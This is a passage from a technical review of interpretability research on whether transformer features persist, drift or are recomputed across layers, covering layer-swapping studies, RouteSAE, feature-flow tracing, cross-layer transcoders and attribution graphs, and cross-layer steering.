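The effect depends on how the model is trained. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories each. When they updated all of a model's weights, the answers to longer stories became readable at later layers, especially in the larger models. When they used LoRA, which made small changes to the attention weights only, the answers became readable at about the same depth for stories of every length. The models whose weights were all updated had lost their general language ability, so they aren't good evidence about ordinary models.

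*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) gives more support to variable timing. It reports that models finish easier tasks, or easier parts of a task, at shallower depths. On multiple-choice questions, for example, early layers already rank the letters A to D above other tokens, and later layers select one of them. This shows that different features appear at different depths within one prompt, but not that the same feature changes depth between prompts.

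Studies that remove or rearrange layers also find that different tasks use the layers differently. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that retrieval depended most on shallow layers and reasoning on middle and deep ones, but the results varied a lot with the model and the measure. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) let pretrained models skip or repeat layers and found that they used the layers more evenly on harder tasks. Both studies make it more plausible that a feature appears at different layers in different prompts, but neither measured where features appear in an unmodified model.

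### Swapping and deleting layers

For a feature to appear at layer 10 on one prompt and at layer 11 on another, both blocks must be able to write it. Attention alone could also delay a feature, but only if some later block can use the information the feature depends on. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested how well blocks can replace one another. They deleted single blocks or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, then ran the modified models on a million tokens from the Pile.

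Models with one block deleted or two blocks swapped kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without further training. Models with more layers lost less accuracy, and swapping two blocks did less damage than deleting one. But changing the first block left the predictions close to useless, as did swapping the last two blocks in Pythia.

Swapping blocks 10 and 11 makes anything block 10 normally writes appear one layer later. If the prediction stays the same, the later blocks evidently don't depend on that output appearing at exactly the usual layer. Training would then do little to make the model produce a feature at the same depth every time.

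That makes variable timing possible but doesn't show that it happens. Two blocks can also be swappable because they do unrelated jobs, in which case neither could write the other's features. Similarly, if deleting block 10 doesn't change a prediction, either another block took over its job or block 10 didn't matter for that token. To distinguish these cases, one could delete the block where a latent normally becomes active and check whether the same latent becomes active at the next block.

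Lad and colleagues also proposed that models go through four stages:

1. Detokenization combines neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering builds features that depend on the context.
3. Prediction ensembling turns these features into candidates for the next token, with many neurons contributing.
4. Residual sharpening removes features that are no longer useful and adjusts the final probabilities.

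Part of the evidence comes from prediction neurons, which raise the probability of particular tokens. They appear around the middle of the model and are most common about 85% of the way through. In the last few layers, neurons that lower probabilities outnumber them.

The stages limit how much a feature's starting layer could vary. If names always form in the early layers, a feature for a person's name shouldn't first appear near the end, at least on the name itself. Attention could still carry it to another token at a much later layer, as happens with John Lennon in the two-hop questions. Lad and colleagues say the boundaries are fuzzy and stages can overlap. Their measurements are averages over many tokens, so some kinds of token may go through the stages at different layers.

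### An SAE that chooses a layer for each token

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, introduced RouteSAE, an SAE that selects one layer for each token and encodes only that layer's vector. Like a multi-layer SAE, it has a single dictionary, which contains 16,384 latents. They trained it on layers from the middle half of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

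RouteSAE uses a small component called the router to choose a layer for each token. The router adds up the token's vectors from all the available layers, multiplies the total by a learned matrix to get one score per layer, and converts the scores into probabilities. RouteSAE then takes the vector from the layer with the highest probability, multiplies it by that probability, and passes the result to an ordinary TopK SAE. Training adjusts the router and the SAE together to reduce the squared reconstruction error.

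The router's weights formed a U shape, with more weight on the shallow and deep ends of the range than on the middle. Deeper layers are usually harder to reconstruct, so one might have expected the router to choose mostly shallow ones. Shi and colleagues take the U shape as a sign that both ends contribute useful features. Their examples include shallow-layer latents for units of weight and the Olympics, and a deeper-layer latent for phrases like "more X than Y".

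But this is mostly evidence that different features have different preferred layers. A latent for the Olympics that is always active at shallow layers would fit the U shape even if it were active at the same layers in every prompt. The router also chooses one layer for all the latents on a token, so it can't detect that one feature is strongest at layer 4 and another at layer 10. It can't show that a latent is active at only one layer either, because the SAE never encodes the other layers.

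RouteSAE's router may not choose the layer where features are strongest. Shi and colleagues describe its probabilities that way, but the router is trained only to reduce reconstruction error. RouteSAE multiplies the chosen layer's vector by its probability p before reconstructing it, so the error also depends on p. If two vectors start at the same size and the SAE reconstructs them with the same relative error, the squared error is 16 times smaller at p = 0.2 than at p = 0.8. Training could therefore favour a router that spreads its probability across layers. Shi and colleagues also found that the routing weights change with the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents, even for the same language model.

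A control version of RouteSAE replaced the router with equal weights for every layer. RouteSAE preserved the model's predictions better than this control and had higher interpretability scores, which GPT-4o assigned to 100 latents from each SAE. So the learned choice of layer has some value. But the control also scored higher than the SAEs trained on a single layer, and it sometimes had more interpretable latents than RouteSAE, so much of the benefit may come simply from training on several layers.

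### Telling the causes apart

Lawson and colleagues measured latents directly, but their variance ratios don't show why a latent is active at different layers in different prompts. The two-hop experiment and the family stories track particular names and answers almost as directly, but they don't connect these to latents. A multi-layer SAE could make that connection, because the possible causes should produce different patterns in its latents.

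If the layer where a feature appears often depends on the word itself, the token should predict that layer. A latent for musical instruments would become active in early layers on "cello" and "violin" and in later layers on the ambiguous "bass". One could measure how much of the variation in a latent's average layer remains when the token is held fixed. If little remains, the rest of the prompt has little influence on the layer.

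The number of inference steps should affect the layer at which a feature appears, even when the token stays the same. The two-hop questions all end in "is", so one could compare "The performer of Imagine is" with "The father of Sean Lennon is" and with longer descriptions of the same man, and see whether a latent for John Lennon becomes active at a later layer when the description takes more steps. If blocks are interchangeable, the token and the number of steps together would not fully predict the layer.

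Before any of these tests, one would have to exclude latents that represent unrelated features at different layers, because their average layer would vary between tokens even if the model computed every feature at a fixed depth.

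## Whether an earlier feature causes the later one

Suppose a latent for French text is active at layer 5, and a matching latent is active at layer 6 on the same tokens. The residual stream may have carried the feature forward, or block 6 may have computed it again from other information and would have done so even without the feature at layer 5. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by matching latents by their directions or by the tokens that activate them, so they have to change something in the model and observe the effect.

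### Four blocks that look the same

The table shows four things block 6 might do to a feature with strength 1 at layer 5. "Other evidence" means information elsewhere in the stream that is present whenever the feature is.

| What block 6 does | Strength at layer 6 | With the feature removed at layer 5 | With the feature hidden from block 6 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes nothing for this feature | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
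| Reads the feature and adds half as much again | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Adds 0.5 because of other evidence | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Cancels the feature and writes 1.5 because of other evidence | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In all four rows, the feature has the same direction at both layers, and its strengths at the two layers are perfectly correlated across tokens. A researcher who only observed the model would therefore treat the four cases alike.

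Removing the feature at layer 5 takes it out of both the running sum and block 6's input. If the feature still appears at layer 6, the block must have computed it from something else. Hiding the feature takes it out of the block's input but leaves it in the sum, which separates the first row (carried) from the second (carried and amplified). In the last row, hiding the feature raises its strength to 2.5 because the block no longer cancels the copy carried from layer 5.

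Amplification may be common, because a feature that stays the same size becomes a smaller share of the residual stream as the stream grows. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Circuit Tracing* that a model has to keep amplifying information to keep it readable, and they report seeing this in practice. At GPT-2 XL's rate of growth, adding only about 4.5% to a feature at each layer would keep its share constant.

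### Tracing a latent back to its source

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, combined matching by direction with an intervention. They start from a latent in the stream after a given block and look for its predecessor in three places: the stream before the block, the output of the block's attention part and the output of its MLP. Each place has its own SAE. The method takes the highest cosine similarity between the latent's direction and any direction in each of the three dictionaries, and interprets the results as follows:

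- If only the previous stream has a close match, the block probably passed the feature on.
- If the previous stream and the attention or MLP output both have one, the block probably processed an existing feature.
- If only the attention or MLP output has one, the feature is probably new.
- If none of them has one, the method has no explanation.

The boundaries between these cases can be unclear. One latent at layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B has a similarity of 0.82 with an MLP latent about datasets and measurements, but only 0.3 with its match in the previous stream, a latent about dark matter. Laptev and colleagues classify it as "processed", though it could almost as easily count as "new".

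They then used text from four datasets to check which predecessors were active on the same token as the latent. The largest group of latents had no active predecessor. They suggest matching errors or sporadic activation as reasons, but a feature whose direction had changed sharply would also fall in this group. Latents with an active predecessor only in the previous stream became more common from about layer 16, and latents with one only in the MLP output became rarer after layer 18. This agrees with the better matches that SAE Match found in later layers.

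The same latent could also belong to different groups on different tokens. For example, a latent that had only an attention predecessor on one token had a 45% chance of appearing elsewhere with a predecessor in the previous stream as well. Variable timing would produce this pattern, since a block might write the feature on one token but receive it already present on another.

### Switching off the predecessor

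To test whether an earlier latent causes a later one, Laptev and colleagues subtracted the earlier latent's direction, multiplied by its activation, and checked whether the later latent switched off. They did this at layers 6, 12 and 18 on 35 texts.

Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest. Latents with a single predecessor lost more activation than those with several. When a latent had predecessors in both the previous stream and a module (the attention part or the MLP), removing the one in the stream sometimes switched off the module's latent too, which suggests that the module had been reading the feature, as in the table's second row. In most cases, though, the later latent switched off only when all its predecessors were removed, and often it stayed active even then.

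The result is more informative when the later latent survives the predecessor's removal. Suppose the predecessor has an activation of 3, and its direction has a dot product of 0.9 with the later latent's encoder weights. Removing the predecessor then lowers the later latent's encoder output by 2.7, even if the block adds nothing. This is a real causal effect, but it follows directly from the addition rule and from choosing a predecessor with a similar direction. Removing the random matches should have less effect because their directions are less similar. A latent that survives must have another source, such as a fresh computation in the block or a predecessor that the matching missed.

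Feature flow is therefore evidence that some features are carried forward unchanged, especially in later layers, and that new features appear in the middle of the model. It can't measure drift well, because a feature whose direction changes enough is no longer matched to its earlier version. It also provides little evidence about how soon features disappear, because it starts from latents that are already active and traces them backward.

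### Steering at several layers

Steering means changing a model's activations to make it write more or less about something. Laptev and colleagues tried to stop Gemma from writing about scientific concepts after the prompt "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is". They picked ten latents, including ones for gravity and particle physics, and used their method to find related latents at other layers. GPT-4o mini then scored the generated text for topic and coherence.

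Suppressing the related latents at all layers up to a chosen one worked better than suppressing them at that layer alone, and was less sensitive to the strength of the intervention. When the goal was instead to add a theme, such as weddings or religion, intervening at several layers usually strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent.

These results are compatible with recomputation, because suppressing a feature once would not stop later blocks from writing it again. But they don't establish recomputation, because the intervention used more latents as well as more layers. Several small changes may also disturb the stream less than one large one, which is the explanation Laptev and colleagues favour.

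A latent's predecessors in earlier layers can represent a different concept. Earlier researchers had found that strongly activating a layer 12 latent for London made Gemma write about fashion and design. Laptev and colleagues traced this latent backwards and found that its predecessors were about fashion. A steering plan that treated the whole chain as "London" would have included these fashion latents.

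### One latent for many layers

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent also contributes to the MLP outputs of all later layers. If r(n) is the stream that reaches the MLP in block n, the latents' activations there are

a(n) = JumpReLU(E(n)r(n))

and the predicted output of that MLP is

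ŷ(n) = D(1→n)a(1) + D(2→n)a(2) + … + D(n→n)a(n)

D(1→n) contains the directions that layer 1 latents write to the MLP output at layer n. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They use the latents to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at one particular output. Each node is an active latent, an input token, a possible output or an error that the transcoder failed to explain. Each arrow shows how much one node contributes to another. For two latents on the same token, the direct contribution through the stream is

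(source activation) × (sum of the source's writes before the target · target's encoder weights)

Suppose the source has an activation of 2 and writes to three MLP outputs before the target reads the stream. If the dot products of its three directions with the target's encoder weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the contribution is 2 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 1.2, and a single arrow represents this total across the three MLP outputs.

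A cross-layer transcoder makes the paths through the graphs much shorter. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only Copenhagen latents at layer 1. A missing latent is also less likely to break the path.

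Ameisen and colleagues found that some latents write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last, and most fall somewhere in between. So later MLPs often write something when an earlier latent is active. This is evidence against features simply being carried forward, since later MLPs would then have nothing to add. The later MLPs could be amplifying the feature, changing its direction, computing it again or computing something that follows from it, and the result doesn't show which.

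### When a shorter circuit is the wrong circuit

Lindsey and colleagues had already described this kind of shortcut in their crosscoder note. If a latent at layer 10 depends on what a layer 1 latent contributes there, a researcher can attribute the effect directly to layer 1 and skip the layers in between. But they warned that "the causal description it provides likely differs from that of the underlying model."

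In the Copenhagen example with separate transcoders, the Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and latents for the city and the country then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph contains none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really does work through them, the shorter, cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it.

The training objective encourages such shortcuts. It includes a penalty for each active latent of

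tanh(c × activation × length of all the latent's directions joined end to end)

where c is a constant. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and writes a direction of length 1 at each of three layers. The joined directions have length √3, so the penalty is tanh(√3c), whereas three separate latents would cost 3 × tanh(c). The single latent costs between 33 and 58% as much, depending on c. Lindsey and colleagues had avoided a discount of this sort in the crosscoder by adding up the lengths. The discount applies whether the model carries the feature forward or computes it three times, so a preference for one long-lasting latent is weak evidence that the model has one long-lasting feature.

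*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small model of logical operations whose true circuit is known. A cross-layer transcoder can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same answers. Suppose block 1 computes "A and B", and block 2 combines the result with C. If all three inputs are available at layer 1, a single latent there could detect "A and B and C" and write the answer at layer 2. The graph would show the correct inputs and output but omit the intermediate feature "A and B".

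### How well the graphs predict interventions

In one test of their transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's prediction, and the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. The figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, because they left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. Still, Barez and colleagues stress that this was a fairly small model.

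The attribution graphs use a corrected version of the replacement model, which adds back the transcoder's errors and keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed for the prompt. It reproduces the original activations exactly, but only because of these corrections. To find out whether it works the same way as the original model, researchers have to make the same change in both and compare the effects.

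On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each latent in turn and measured the change in later ones. The graph's ranking of these effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured ranking. They also made the same change in the original and corrected models, and one layer later the resulting changes in the stream had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The two models differed more over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Separate transcoders had broadly similar results, so the long arrows don't seem to make prediction much worse overall, even if they hide some steps.

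A direct arrow is almost certain to pass an intervention test, because its effect follows from fixed weights once the attention patterns are frozen. A harder test is whether the next arrow along the path also has the predicted effect. For instance, suppressing latents for Michael Jordan made the model much less likely to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", but had comparatively little effect on the latents for "sport". This matched a graph in which the two groups contribute along separate paths.

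Ameisen and colleagues often had to set latents to negative values to change the model's output, because setting them to zero wasn't enough. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one token to another. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to the repeated "Aunt" that directs attention there.

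### Training latents to predict the next layer

Most dictionaries get no reward for having latents that correspond from one layer to the next. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, added one. Each layer has its own latents, and training proceeds backwards from the output. For layer n, it repeats these steps:

1. The encoder for layer n turns the stream into 32 active latents.
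2. The decoder uses these to predict the stream at layer n+1.
3. The encoder for layer n+1, which training has already fixed, turns the prediction into latents.
4. Training adjusts layer n's encoder and decoder to bring these latents closer to the ones that the real stream at layer n+1 produces.

In an earlier phase of training, with 64 active latents, each layer learns to predict the next stream vector directly. Kaneko and colleagues applied the method to eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B.

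To measure correspondence, they multiplied the decoder at one layer by the encoder at the next, which gives the strength of the link between every pair of latents. In GPT-2 large, a latent's five strongest links made up 54.5% of its total link strength on average, compared with 23.1% for ordinary SAEs and 37.4% for crosscoders.

Training rewards something close to this, so comparison with a control is more informative. Kaneko and colleagues continued training a second copy for just as long, but kept the old goal of predicting the stream vector. In this control, the top five links made up only 31.4%. They also predicted each latent's encoder output at one layer from the encoder outputs at the layer before, which explained 60.0% of the variance with the new method and 37.4% with the control. The two versions predicted the stream almost equally well, with an FVU of 0.142 for the new method and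 0.137 for the control.

This strongly supports an instrument effect. Two dictionaries can describe the same model about equally accurately but differ in how orderly its features appear from layer to layer. The method also seems to be the closest anyone has come to training with a penalty for changes between layers, though it rewards predictable latents rather than persistent ones. For example, a latent for "bank" followed by one for "money" could satisfy it.

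Some of the predictability comes from the stream's similarity between layers. Kaneko and colleagues explained 32.3% of the variance, averaged over the eight models, by using the earlier vector unchanged as the prediction for the next layer. Their method explained 58.7%. A version with one encoder shared by all layers had weaker correspondence than even ordinary SAEs. This is consistent with directions changing between layers, but it may only mean that a shared encoder fits each layer less well when the layers have different contents.

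They also followed individual latents through GPT-2 large. One for praise, such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, with its strongest link making up 31%, 29% and 27% of the total at the three steps. A latent for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it, while latents for attributing statements merged. A grammatical latent gradually lost its successor as its strongest link's share fell from 17% to 7%. These chains include both persistent and short-lived features, but they are based on link strengths, which don't measure whether the linked latents are active together.

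A language model judged that the descriptions of linked latents matched the same concept in 72% of 50 pairs. The rate was 48% for a type of SAE trained to preserve the studied model's output, and 2% for random pairs.

Kaneko and colleagues steered models by changing latents at every layer to make text more positive or answers more truthful. They adjusted the strength of the changes so that each method altered the output probabilities by the same amount. Their method had the largest steering effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and its lead over every alternative was statistically significant in 12. In seven of the eight models, removing their method's most active latents also changed the output more than removing those of other methods.

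Both tests show that the latents affect the output, but not that one latent causes the next. Testing that would require switching off the praise latent at layer 14 and checking whether the one at layer 15 disappears, which Kaneko and colleagues don't report doing.

### What changes in a diagram and a steering plan

Suppose a feature for "this text is a contract" has strength 1 at each of layers 5 to 8. Block 9 uses it to make "shall" more likely than "will", and someone wants to prevent this by reducing the feature's strength at layer 8 to 0.

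| What happens after layer 5 | Circuit diagram | Strength at layer 8 after subtracting 1 at layer 5 only | Strength at layer 8 after subtracting 1 at each of layers 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stream carries the feature unchanged | One node, with an arrow to block 9 | 0 | −3 |
| Each block cancels the feature and computes it again from the words | Four nodes, each with its own arrow from the words, and only the last with an arrow to block 9 | 1 | 0 |

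The plan that works best in one case fails in the other. Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding a cross-layer latent's directions at every layer can count the same effect several times, which is the overshoot in the first row. They avoid it by calculating the changed MLP outputs once and holding them fixed over a chosen range of layers.

If the feature persists but its direction changes from layer to layer, the diagram still needs only one node, with one direction listed per layer. Subtracting the feature once is enough, but an intervention at layer 8 must use the layer 8 direction.

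If the "contract" feature lasts only until block 6 turns it into "an obligation comes next", the diagram needs two nodes with an arrow between them. Removing "contract" at layer 5 would prevent the second feature from forming, while removing it at layer 7 would have no effect.

If the stream carries the feature unchanged but other latents push the "contract" latent out of the top 32 at layers 6 and 7, a diagram of active latents would have a gap at those layers, and block 8 would seem to compute the feature anew. Setting the latent to zero at layer 6 would have no effect because it is already zero, but subtracting the feature's direction from the stream would still remove the feature.
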